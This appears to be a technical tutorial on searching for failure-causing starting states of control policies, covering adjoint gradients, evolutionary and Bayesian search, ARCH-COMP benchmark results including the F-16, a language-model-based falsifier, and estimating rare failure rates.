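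Gradient ascent finds the same answer without computing eigenvectors. The gradient of J, 2Px₀, points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest. After each step, the search has to move the point back to the admissible set, an operation called projection. On the unit circle, the simplest version replaces x₀ with Px₀ divided by its length. This never lowers the cost, because a convex function such as J never lies below its tangent plane at x₀, and the new point is where that plane is highest on the circle.

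| Step | Start | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.33 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10.6 |
| 2 | (0.188, 0.982) | 13.4 |

Random sampling would also do well here, because about one in eight starts on the circle costs more than 13. But suppose the state has 50 coordinates, and a start along one direction costs 13.45 while a start along any of the other 49 costs 1.07. The average cost is 1.32, and a random start has practically no chance of costing more than 13. From a typical random start, two gradient steps reach a cost of 13.4.

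The worst start also depends on the shape of the admissible set. If each coordinate may range from −1 to 1, the worst start is the corner (1, 1), with a cost of 18.1. A convex cost always reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, but a box in 50 dimensions has 2⁵⁰ corners, and the leading eigenvector doesn't identify the worst one.

### Differentiating through a rollout

Most closed loops are nonlinear, so there is no single matrix P. The tester can still compute the gradient at any given start by applying the chain rule backwards along the rollout. Suppose the cost is the sum of c(xₜ) over steps 0 to n. The adjoint method then works as follows:

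1. Run the rollout from x₀ and store the states.
2. At each state, compute Aₜ, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. It equals ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x).
3. At the last step, set λₙ = ∇c(xₙ).
4. Work backwards with λₜ = ∇c(xₜ) + Aₜᵀλₜ₊₁.
5. The result λ₀ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the start. Move x₀ a little way along it, project back onto the admissible set and repeat.

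The second term of Aₜ accounts for how the policy reacts to a changed state. Without it, the calculation would describe a robot that replays the same actions from every starting state. If the policy is a neural network, automatic differentiation software computes this term.

In the linear example, a two-step rollout from (1, 0) visits (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0). The backward pass gives λ₂ = (0.5, 0), λ₁ = (1.25, 1) and λ₀ = (2.625, 3). Although the second coordinate is zero throughout the rollout, it has the larger entry in λ₀, so a small increase in its starting value would raise the cost more than the same increase in the first. Estimating the gradient by perturbing each coordinate would take an extra rollout per coordinate, whereas the adjoint method takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of coordinates.

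Researchers in fluid mechanics use this loop to find the smallest disturbance that makes a smooth flow turbulent. A flow has no policy, but the problem is otherwise the same because the disturbance acts only at time zero. In *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (2014), Kerswell, Pringle and Willis report successful searches over starting states with 100,000 to a million coordinates. *Nonlinear non-modal stability and minimal perturbations in electroconvection driven by unipolar injection* (2026) notes that the method is still common in the field.

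In *An optimization framework for analyzing nonlinear stability due to sparse finite-amplitude perturbations*, Heide and Hemati (2023) keep the size of the initial disturbance fixed and choose each step length with a line search. They stop when the gradient is parallel to the disturbance, because no move that preserves its size can then improve it. To save memory, they store the state only at intervals and recompute the states in between during the backward pass.

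The worst starting state for a linear approximation can be a poor guide to the worst one for the nonlinear system. Kerswell and colleagues show this with a two-coordinate system that has two resting states, one of them at the origin. The system returns to the origin if its second coordinate starts below 1 and settles in the other state if it starts above 1. The smallest disturbance that moves it from the origin to the other state therefore has length 1 and points at 90 degrees to the first axis. Tiny disturbances, however, grow most when they point at 48 degrees to that axis. A tester who enlarged a disturbance in that direction would see no failure until its length reached 1.35, and would overstate the safe distance by 35%.

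### Testing neural controllers

Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, adapted the adjoint method to falsification. Their tester has no access to the equations, but it can get linear approximations of the closed loop from the modelling software at points along a rollout. It uses these in place of Aₜ in the backward pass.

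The robustness degree is awkward to differentiate because it takes minima and maxima over time. Yaghoubi and Fainekos instead find the moment in the rollout that determines it and the nearest point where the requirement would be about to fail. They then reduce the squared distance between that point and the rollout's state at that moment. Each update moves the starting state against the gradient of this distance and clips it to its permitted box. The next step is longer if the robustness degree fell and shorter if it did not. The gradient search takes over when random sampling or simulated annealing (a random search that sometimes accepts worse points) stops making progress.

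This method was tested on a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds into the run.

| Search | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradients | 50 of 50 | 87 |
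| Annealing with gradients | 50 of 50 | 62 |

Gradients alone did not push the robustness degree below zero. From three hand-picked initial guesses, the local search cut it from about 0.2 to 0.0003 or less. The experiment varied only the steam flow during the run, not the starting state, although the method covers both. It is therefore only indirect evidence about searches over starting states, but it is good evidence for combining gradients with random sampling.

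*NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) searches over starting states. It trains a neural network on a few dozen rollouts to predict sensitivity, the change in a later state that results from a given change in the start. A second network learns the inverse, which is how to change the start to move a later state by a given amount. The tester picks a target state, such as a point inside an obstacle, and a time. The method runs the system from a random start, measures how far it is from the target at that time, changes the start by the amount the second network predicts, and runs the system again.

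Goyal and Duggirala tried this on 14 systems, including a quadrotor and a car in a valley, both controlled by neural networks. One correction reduced the distance to the target to between 8% and 74% of the original, and five reduced it to between 0.6% and 31%. On 13 of the 14 systems, at least one of the ten targets had an error above 10%, although Goyal and Duggirala describe the error as below 10% in almost all cases. The car's inverse network had an average relative error of 70%, but five corrections still reduced the distance to between 3% and 12% of the original, because each correction used a new run of the real system.

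Training the inverse network took between 10 minutes and almost two hours, and each search afterwards took less than a second. The training time is worthwhile when a tester has many targets to try on the same closed loop. On some problems, S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, found a violation sooner.

In the more recent *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) learn the dynamics themselves. They first fit a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that outputs the rate of change of the state, and then use symbolic regression to look for a short formula that behaves like the network. A standard optimiser uses the formula's exact derivatives to search for the rollout with the lowest robustness degree. They then run the real system with the proposed input, and if no violation occurs, they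 add the new data to the next round of training.

They tested the method on a neural controller that holds a magnet in the air, a benchmark from the ARCH-COMP falsification contest. With a budget of ten experiments on the real system, it found violations of the first requirement in all ten trials, after an average of three experiments. Random sampling needed 39, and FReaK, another tool that learns a model, needed two. The second requirement is harder to violate because it allows larger deviations from the target position. For this requirement, the new method averaged 2.4 experiments and FReaK averaged 31. For the third, the new method succeeded in only six of ten trials, with an average of 4.8 experiments, while FReaK succeeded in all ten but averaged more than 160.

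Kötz and colleagues hold the starting state fixed and search over the input signal. Searching over the starting state too would be a small change to the optimisation, but the training runs would then have to begin from many different states. The method doesn't yet handle systems that switch between modes, so it can't be used on many robots.

It also replaces each minimum in the robustness degree with a smooth approximation, −(1/k)·log Σe^(−k·aᵢ), with k = 2. For 100 equal margins of 2, this gives −0.3, which looks like a violation although the true minimum is 2. Kötz and colleagues therefore recalculate the exact robustness degree on the real system before they count a result.

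### Local maxima and flat regions

The usual way to deal with local maxima is to restart the search from many random points. If the search reaches the worst starting state from only 1% of the admissible set, 100 random restarts will all miss it 37% of the time, and 300 will all miss it 5% of the time. Heide and Hemati suggest a supplement that takes less computation, which is to solve the linear approximation and start the search from its worst direction and from the opposite one. The two directions are equally bad in the linear system but usually not in the nonlinear one.

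Flat regions stop the search even earlier. The braking car's impact speed is zero for every starting state from which it stops in time, so the gradient there is zero too. Scoring these states by the distance left when the car stops gives the search a nonzero gradient. For a start at 30 metres and 15 metres per second, that distance shrinks at a rate of about 3.75 metres for each extra metre per second, so the search correctly moves towards higher speeds.

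### Contacts and switches

Suppose the car's software checks the distance ten times a second. At 15 metres per second the car covers 1.5 metres between checks, so braking begins somewhere between 28.5 and 30 metres from the queue. Starting slightly closer usually means braking closer to the queue by the same amount, and stopping with that much less to spare. The derivative of the margin with respect to the starting distance is therefore 1 almost everywhere. But every 1.5 metres, braking begins one check earlier and the margin jumps back up. Moving the start from 60 metres to 50 lowers the margin by only 1 metre, not the 10 metres expected from the gradient.

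A bounce causes the same error. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) simulates a point that moves down at constant speed and rebounds from a surface. A higher start delays the bounce, so the point ends up lower. The simulator's derivative treats the number of steps before the bounce as fixed, so it implies that a higher start leads to a higher final position. The gradient therefore has the wrong sign, however short the time step is.

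Soft contacts, where bodies press slightly into each other, avoid that problem if the time steps are short enough. But they make the motion less realistic, and as *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) explains, the gradients become erratic again as the contacts get stiffer. Paulus and colleagues keep the contacts hard and shorten the time step automatically when bodies collide. If bodies never touch, as when a billiard ball misses its target, the gradient is zero, so they also add a small artificial force between separated bodies. They add it only in the backward pass, which leaves the simulated motion unchanged.

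The cost landscape can be rugged even when the gradients are correct. *Rethinking Optimization with Differentiable Simulation from a Global Perspective* (2022) finds that the cost for a bouncing ball varies fairly smoothly with the ball's initial horizontal speed but has many local optima as the vertical speed changes, because the vertical speed affects when and where the ball bounces.

Averaging gradients over a batch of nearby starts doesn't necessarily reveal the error. In the car example, nearly every start gives a derivative of 1, so the batch looks consistent. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) makes the general point that sampled gradients can have low variance even when their average is badly wrong. An alternative is to estimate the slope using only the costs of randomly shifted starts. This estimate is noisier, but it accounts for jumps in the cost.

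Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, study mixtures of the two estimates. The standard mixture gives more weight to the estimate with the lower variance, which for the car would put all the weight on the wrong gradient. They add a test that discards the simulator's gradient if the costs in a batch vary more than the gradients can explain. On simulated robots, weighting by variance worked well without the test. But those policies were trained for good average performance, and the weighting may work less well in a search for the single worst start, which can lie right beside a jump.

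### Chaotic loops

The backward pass multiplies together the derivative matrices of all the steps. If a small difference grows by 5% a step, after 200 steps it is 17,000 times larger, and its contribution to the gradient grows by the same factor. The gradient can be correct and still useless, because it describes the cost only very close to the current start. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found that the variance of such gradients grew exponentially with rollout length for a simulated four-legged robot. They differentiated with respect to the policy's parameters, but the same product of matrices appears when the tester differentiates with respect to the start.

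Trained policies can cause this sensitivity. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured how quickly nearby rollouts separate in seven simulated control tasks. Small differences did not grow exponentially in any task when no controller was acting, but under policies from three training methods they did in all four of the more complex tasks, which involved a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. For one walking policy, changing the initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees produced a clearly different rollout after about 50 steps.

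No one can set a real robot's torso to within 0.0005 degrees, so a worst start that depends on such precision is hard to reproduce. The average cost over a small region around it is more informative and smoother to search. Metz and colleagues point out that estimating the slope of such an average from costs alone can be more accurate than differentiating. This estimate takes a lot of computation when there are many coordinates.

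Shortening the rollout also helps. *A stabilized march approach to adjoint-based sensitivity analysis of chaotic flows* (Thakur and Nadarajah, 2025) describes a method that averages ordinary adjoint gradients over many short stretches. A tester can likewise start the search with a short rollout and lengthen it gradually. Kerswell and colleagues warn that a rollout that is too short can end before the growth that leads to failure is visible, while one that is too long makes the search oversensitive to the starting state.

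### Errors in a learned model

A learned model can be accurate on ordinary states but wrong on the ones a search chooses. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) reports this problem in a planner that adjusted both states and actions by gradient descent. The optimiser found tiny changes to a state that made the model predict success from almost anywhere, although no real system would behave that way. A search for the worst starting state also optimises the state given to the model, so it may exploit the same kind of error.

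Running each candidate on the true system removes these false alarms. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) runs its candidates in a simulator and uses the results to improve a model that predicts the robustness degree directly. The gradient of this prediction steers a generator of candidate tests. Failures that the model misses are harder to catch, because the search is not steered toward regions where the model wrongly predicts safe rollouts, and so no runs from those regions correct the error. Setting aside part of the simulation budget for starts chosen without the model gives the tester some chance of finding those failures.

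## Searching when only a simulator is available

Many testers have no equations or usable gradients, only a simulator, such as a compiled program from a supplier. They can still pick a start, run the closed loop and score the result. Every search method for this situation repeats the same loop:

1. Propose a start from the admissible set.
2. Simulate the closed loop from that start.
3. Score the rollout, usually by its robustness degree, which is negative when the rollout violates the requirement.
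4. Use the scores so far to choose the next proposal.

The methods differ mainly in step 4. Simulations usually take most of the time, so testers compare methods by how many simulations they need to find a violation.

The yearly ARCH-COMP contest makes this comparison on shared benchmarks. The rules described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) give each tool ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Most of the benchmarks fix the starting state, and the tools search over inputs that change during the run, such as a car's throttle. One benchmark, a model of an F-16 fighter, has no changing inputs, so the tools search only over its starting state.

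### Random sampling and corners

Uniform sampling leaves out step 4 and draws every start independently from the admissible set. If a share p of the set leads to failure, finding the first failure takes 1/p simulations on average. If the failing region covers 0.2% of the set, 1,500 simulations will miss it only 5% of the time. Noise doesn't affect the sampling, and all the simulations can run in parallel.

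Extra coordinates matter only because they tend to shrink p. Suppose a system fails whenever every coordinate is in the top fifth of its range. That region fills 0.8% of a box with three coordinates, but about a ten-millionth of a box with ten.

Both cases occur in the 2026 contest. In one benchmark, five simulated cars follow each other, and the gap between the last two must not exceed 40. Random sampling found a violation after 10.4 simulations on average, sooner than six of the seven other tools listed. In another, a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Random sampling found no violation in any of its ten attempts, although full throttle with no braking would break the limit. A random draw seldom puts the throttle near its maximum at several moments in a row.

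Testing the corners of the box takes few simulations and can supplement other searches. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, describe how the tool Breach did this. It tried up to 64 corners, then added evenly spread points to reach 100 simulations, and finally ran a local search from the most promising points. It found a violation of the speed limit after 11 simulations in each of 50 attempts. Ernst and colleagues note that when Breach consistently needs fewer than 100 simulations, extreme values or a short random search are probably enough to break the requirement.

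### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods keep a population of starts and breed the next population from the best of them. A widely used version is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It works as follows:

1. Draw a handful of starts from a normal distribution around the current best guess.
2. Simulate them all and rank them by score.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best half.
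4. Stretch the distribution along directions in which the good starts lay, shrink it along the others, and draw again.

With three coordinates, each round usually simulates seven starting states, so 50 rounds take 350 simulations. When the distribution has shrunk almost to a point, the search restarts elsewhere, often with more starting states per round.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so a sudden jump in the score hinders it no more than a gentle slope. A flat region still stops it, because starting states with equal scores can't be ranked. ForeSee, a contest tool that uses CMA-ES, found a way to make the car break its speed limit in eight of ten attempts, after 473 simulations on average.

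Simulated annealing is a simpler, related method that moves a single point instead of a population. The tool ATheNA combines it with a score that engineers write by hand after studying the model. For the speed limit, this score rewards high throttle and low braking, but ATheNA still failed in all ten attempts.

### Bayesian optimisation

When each simulation takes minutes, it makes sense to use more computation to decide which start to test next. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the scores so far. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby starts have similar scores. For every untested start, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is small near tested starts and large far from them. An acquisition rule then uses these two numbers to choose the next start.

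Suppose the surrogate makes these predictions of the robustness degree for three untested starts.

| Start | Prediction | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.003% |
| B | 5 | 3 | −1 | 4.8% |
| C | 11 | 6.2 | −1.4 | 3.8% |

A search that used only the predictions would simulate A, which is almost certainly safe. A rule based on the lowest plausible value picks C, about which least is known, while one that maximises the chance of a violation picks B. After the simulation, the method refits the surrogate and applies the rule again.

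The smoothness assumption fails where the cost jumps. Part-X, an algorithm in the toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo, therefore divides the box into smaller regions and fits a separate Gaussian process in each. Khandait (2024) describes another local approach in *ARCH-COMP 2024*, in which the tool Moonlight runs several small searches at once and keeps moving simulations to the most promising one.

Fitting the surrogate also becomes slow, since doubling the number of simulations makes it take about eight times as long. In many dimensions, most of the box is far from any tested start, and the surrogate gives little guidance there. Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser never found a violation of the car's speed limit in ten attempts. This is weak evidence against the method because the tool had to split its 1,500 simulations among ten requirements for the same car.

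### Learning a substitute for the simulator

Bayesian optimisation models only the score. Other tools learn a model of the system's dynamics. They search that model, check the results on the real system and retrain the model if necessary, as Kötz and colleagues do. ARIsTEO does this for simulations that take hours. It starts from a single run and fits a simple formula that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs.

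FReaK uses a richer model, converting the state into a larger set of features that evolve roughly linearly (Koopman linearisation). For a linear model, a solver can compute the reachable states and directly find the rollout with the lowest robustness degree.

In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) offer both kinds of surrogate in a tool called FlexiFal. The first is a neural network that predicts the state from the starting state, the inputs and the time. It lets the tester use existing attack algorithms designed to fool image classifiers. But it needs a lot of data. For the F-16, they recorded 3.5 million states and trained the network for 1.4 hours.

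Their second surrogate is a decision tree that predicts the robustness degree, and it is much quicker to build. The algorithm works in five steps:

1. Simulate a set of random starts and fit the tree to their scores.
2. Find the leaves with a negative predicted score or, if there are none, the leaf with the score closest to zero.
3. Follow the branches from that leaf back to the root and collect the conditions along the way.
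4. Simulate random starts that meet all those conditions.
5. If none of them fails, add the new runs to the data and build the tree again.

The conditions describe a box of suspicious starts in terms an engineer can read, such as every start with a roll angle below some value. This description is more useful for repairing a policy than a single failing point. However, a tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it needs many branches to approximate a diagonal boundary.

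### Which method suits which problem

These are rules of thumb, since no contest has varied the three factors separately.

| Method | Number of coordinates | Noise in the score | Time per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | any, if failures fill enough of the set | harmless | up to a few seconds |
| Evolutionary search | up to a few hundred | moderate, with larger populations | up to a few seconds |
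| Bayesian optimisation | up to about 20 | moderate, if the surrogate includes it | minutes |
| Learned dynamics | depends on how simple the motion is | little | minutes to hours |

The contest gives little guidance on noise, because its repeated attempts average over randomness in the tools, not in the simulated systems. Kundu and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic systems. When the rollout is random, repeat runs can use up most of the simulation budget. If scores from one start have standard deviation s, separating two starts whose average scores differ by δ takes about 8s²/δ² runs per start for the difference to be two standard errors above zero. With s = 4 and δ = 2, that is 32 runs per start. It is usually better to search with few repeats and do many only for the final candidates.

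If failures are so rare that no run comes near one, none of the guided methods has anything to follow.

### The F-16 benchmark

Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, published the aircraft model as a challenge for verification tools. The policy under test is an autopilot that should pull the aircraft out of a dive before it hits the ground. The model has 16 continuous variables, and the autopilot switches between manoeuvres according to fixed rules. The adversary chooses three angles at time zero:

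| Angle | Admissible range | In degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0.2π to 0.2833π | 36 to 51 |
| Pitch | −0.4π to −0.35π | −72 to −63 |
| Yaw | −0.375π to −0.125π | −67.5 to −22.5 |

Every run therefore begins in a steep, banked dive. The requirement is that the altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds. The 2026 contest has these results:

| Tool | Method | Attempts that found a crash | Mean simulations |
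|---|---|---|---|
| ATheNA | simulated annealing with a hand-written score | 10 of 10 | 45.9 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 10 of 10 | 123.0 |
| ARIsTEO | learned dynamics | 10 of 10 | 147.0 |
| FlexiFal | decision tree | 10 of 10 | 388.5 |
| Part-X | regional Gaussian processes | 0 of 10 | none |

Several tools have no result on this benchmark, and the attribution of 45.9 to ATheNA and 147.0 to ARIsTEO is inferred from the order of the columns. Ψ-TaLiRo and FlexiFal have the same figures in the previous year's report, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). That report also lists 171.9 for either ATheNA or ARIsTEO, and 1.0 for FReaK, which did not enter in 2026.

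ATheNA's hand-written score for the F-16 rewards a large initial roll angle and a low initial pitch angle, which directs the search toward one edge of the box. Engineers who already know the system can reasonably use such knowledge, but the 45.9 then reflects that knowledge as well as the search.

The other results are hard to reconcile. Ψ-TaLiRo samples 100 starts before its surrogate guides the search, and it took a median of 125 simulations. At least half of its attempts therefore found no crash in the first 100 starts, which suggests that no more than 1% or 2% of the box is dangerous. Yet FReaK, which according to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues needs one random simulation to build its model, found a crash after a single simulation in all ten attempts. That would be almost impossible if its first start were uniformly random. FReaK may choose its first start differently, its count may leave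 out a simulation, or the tools may have run slightly different versions of the aircraft.

With a budget of 2,000 simulations, Part-X found no crash in any attempt, and its 95% confidence bounds put the dangerous share of the box at zero. Four other tools had found crashes in the same box. The organisers check most submitted failures with an independent program, but it doesn't yet support the F-16 model, so they can't use it to determine which results are right.

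Crashing the F-16 looked much harder in 2019. One tool found a crash in seven of 50 attempts, Breach in one and a third tool in none. The limit was 300 simulations, and the pitch and yaw ranges were different, with the nose pointing straight down or beyond. The improvement since then may be due as much to the new ranges as to better tools. Breach's single success took 297 simulations. A box with three coordinates has only eight corners, so the 2019 crashes were evidently not at the corners.

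### A language model as the searcher

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published LLM-Falsifier, which uses a large language model for step 4. The prompt contains the requirement as a formula, the name and range of each input, and the name of the output the requirement restricts. It also lists the ten most recent proposals with their robustness degrees and a few readings of the output from each run. The model replies with one new proposal, the simulator runs it, and the result is added to the list, which starts empty.

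The prompt also includes what they call a critical-time witness, the moment in each run that determined the robustness degree, and the output at that moment. For "altitude stays above zero", the witness is the moment of lowest altitude. For two conditions joined by "and", it comes from the condition with the smaller margin. If the requirement nests one time window inside another, the witness comes from the inner window. For example, if the altitude must always return above some level within three seconds, the witness is the highest point in the worst three-second window, since lowering that point would lower the score. Yaghoubi and Fainekos aimed their gradient search at the same kind of moment.

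Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier with the tools from the 2025 contest on 21 requirements. They ranked tools by number of successful attempts, then by mean number of simulations. With gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. It was allowed 100 simulations per attempt, while the contest allowed 1,500. Among the contest tools, FReaK was best on 20 of the 21 requirements.

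LLM-Falsifier found a crash on the F-16 with its first simulation in all ten attempts, tying with FReaK. This result matters most for a worst-start search because the F-16 requirement is the only one of the 21 that varies the starting state, but it covers a single system with three coordinates. The other 20 requirements vary inputs over time. Ten of them concern the car with automatic transmission, six the line of cars, three a levitating magnet and one a steam condenser.

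Success on the other 20 may not carry over. Some tools build an input piece by piece and watch how the system responds, which is impossible when the adversary can choose only the starting state. In 2019, a tool based on reinforcement learning needed only one simulation for each of the four gear-change requirements, but it couldn't run the F-16 benchmark.

LLM-Falsifier did badly where the names give little information or the robustness degree is flat. It never found a violation of two of the gear-change requirements, because gears take whole-number values and the robustness degree is the same for most inputs. It also failed on the steam condenser and on one version of the magnet requirement, and it succeeded in only one of ten attempts on another version.

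Two newer tools in the 2026 contest make LLM-Falsifier's lead less clear. CRLFal, a reinforcement learning tool, needed 4.5 simulations on one of the car-following requirements where LLM-Falsifier came first with 17.1, although CRLFal searched a more restricted set of inputs. GLLMPro, another tool that gets its proposals from a language model, broke the limits on car speed and engine speed with its first simulation in every attempt. A different team built GLLMPro, so its results are good evidence that the first-try successes are real.

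### Names, extremes or memory

For six of the 21 requirements, LLM-Falsifier found a violation on the first simulation in every attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the model's reasoning about what the variables mean. A separate open-source model, whose reasoning they could read, concluded from the variable names alone that high throttle and low braking would break the speed limit.

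They also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. It used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano. The barest prompt gave only numbered inputs, their ranges and past scores. The next version added the names and the formula, and the full prompt added the output readings and the critical time. These are the mean numbers of simulations for the six requirements:

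| Requirement | Numbers only | With names and formula | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 25.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Engine speed | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Magnet position | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap between cars, upper limit | 11.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap between cars, lower limit | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F-16 altitude | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Every attempt succeeded except one on car speed with the barest prompt. The names and formula made a large difference for car speed and the upper limit on the gap, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects. They made no difference for the magnet or the F-16. Extra information could also lower the success rate. On another car-following requirement, all ten attempts succeeded with the bare prompt, but only five did with the names and formula.

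A preference for extreme values could explain much of the remaining success. A tester who tries the F-16 box's eight corners in random order finds a crash after 4.5 simulations on average if one corner leads to a crash, and after 3 if two do. The bare prompt's 3.3 is in the same range, and ATheNA's hint also points to extreme angles. Neither contest report includes a corner test on the current ranges, so this is a guess, but checking it would take only eight simulations.

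A search that starts with corners has a useful built-in assumption about where violations are likely, so it can succeed on its first simulation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues argue that a numerical optimiser could hardly do so, because it has no information at that point. In 2019, Breach, which starts with corners, violated the lower limit on the gap between cars with its first simulation in all 50 attempts. It needed two simulations for engine speed, three for the upper limit on the gap and 11 for car speed. So four of the six first-try successes are on requirements that a simple corner search had already solved within 11 simulations.

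The language model may also have seen the benchmarks during training. They are public, and the contest reports include ATheNA's hints, including the one for the F-16. Removing the names makes recall harder but doesn't rule it out, since the unusual ranges could identify the problem. The published experiments don't test for recall. Reversing the sign of an angle, shifting the ranges, or swapping the labels for throttle and brake could test for it, and using an unpublished system would be a better test. With the same prompt, the larger model needed one simulation for the F-16 and the smaller one needed 3.2. Better reasoning, a stronger tendency to choose extreme values, or better recall could each explain the gap.

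For a tester with a private simulator, the time a proposal takes matters more than the explanation. A proposal from gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds on the car benchmark, so the method makes most sense when a simulation takes at least that long. The tester should first run a few simulations from the corners of the range of starting states.

### What to ask for in the record

A claim that a search found a bad start, or found none, is only as reliable as the record of the search. The budget should include every simulation, whatever its purpose. Khandait notes that the contest's counts for the neural-network version of FlexiFal left out the simulations that produced its training data. For the decision-tree version, the team chose the size of the first data set by trial and error, which is extra work that a new user would have to repeat.

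Averages that include only successful attempts can also mislead. On one car-following requirement, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a mean of 58.6 simulations per success, while FReaK succeeded in all ten, with a mean of 176.7. If the five failed attempts are counted at 100 simulations each, LLM-Falsifier used 159 simulations per violation found, which is much closer to FReaK's 176.7.

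The record should list the random seed and outcome of every attempt, including the failures. Ten successes in ten attempts don't prove that a method always works, because one that succeeds only 74% of the time would do the same in about one set of ten out of 20. The record should also list each restart with its best score, so a reader can see whether separate searches reached the same starting state. A seed isn't enough to reproduce a language model's proposals, so the tester should save the model version, the prompts and the replies.

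Search methods should be compared with random sampling on the same simulator, over the same admissible set and with the same budget. The F-16 benchmark lacks this baseline. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random sampling there as zero successes, but according to the 2025 contest report, nobody ran it. A reader therefore can't tell whether 123 simulations is a good result or about what chance would achieve.

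Finally, someone should replay the start outside the search tool. The contest's checking program confirms that each submitted input is within its permitted range and violates the requirement. In one case it rejected valid inputs because a throttle angle just under the limit of 61.2 degrees had become exactly 61.2 when the tool saved it to a file. The record should therefore give the start at full precision, along with the simulator's version and settings. The contest also asks teams to package their tools with everything needed to run them, and *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how the organisers then run all the packages on the same hardware. For the F-16, a replay needs only three angles and a copy of the simulator.

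## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur

A yes/no score gives a search no guidance until a run fails. If a walking robot falls in one run out of 100,000, a thousand simulations will almost certainly all score zero. Randomness in the rollouts also makes starts hard to compare. The robot might fall once in a thousand runs from one start and once in a million from another, but ten runs from each will nearly always all score zero. A robustness degree helps only if the near misses begin close to the starts that lead to failure.

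### What random testing misses

Suppose the tester draws N starts independently from some distribution, and a run from a random start fails with probability p. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them succeed is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

If the probability p that a random start leads to failure is 1/110,000, ten thousand random starts miss the failure about 91% of the time. With 110,000 starts, the chance of missing it is 37%, and with 220,000 it is 13.5%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 330,000 starts.

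The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate p when N independent runs produce no failures. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A policy with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in N runs more than 95% of the time. This 95% confidence bound is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they have treated more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for confidence bounds doesn't work here, because its margin of error depends on the observed failure rate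 and would be zero if there were no failures.

Ten thousand runs without a failure therefore put p below 1 in 3,300. For the policy that fails once in 110,000 runs, this limit is correct but 33 times the true rate. An operator with a million runs a day could conclude only that fewer than about 300 would fail each day, when the true average is about nine.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

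The failure predictor originated with Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They start from the fact that a learned policy fails often early in its training, when it is still weak. Those failures contain information about which starts are difficult, and the training software has usually recorded them already. A failure predictor is a neural network that learns from these records to estimate the probability of failure from a given starting condition. The search has four steps:

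1. Collect rollouts from training, each with its starting condition, the version of the policy that produced it and whether it failed.
2. Train the predictor to estimate the probability of failure from the starting condition and the version.
3. Draw a large batch of candidate starts from the ordinary distribution and compute the predictor's estimate for each, with the version set to the finished policy.
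4. Simulate the start with the highest estimate. If the policy doesn't fail, draw a new batch and repeat.

The method saves time because evaluating the predictor takes far less computation than running the simulator.

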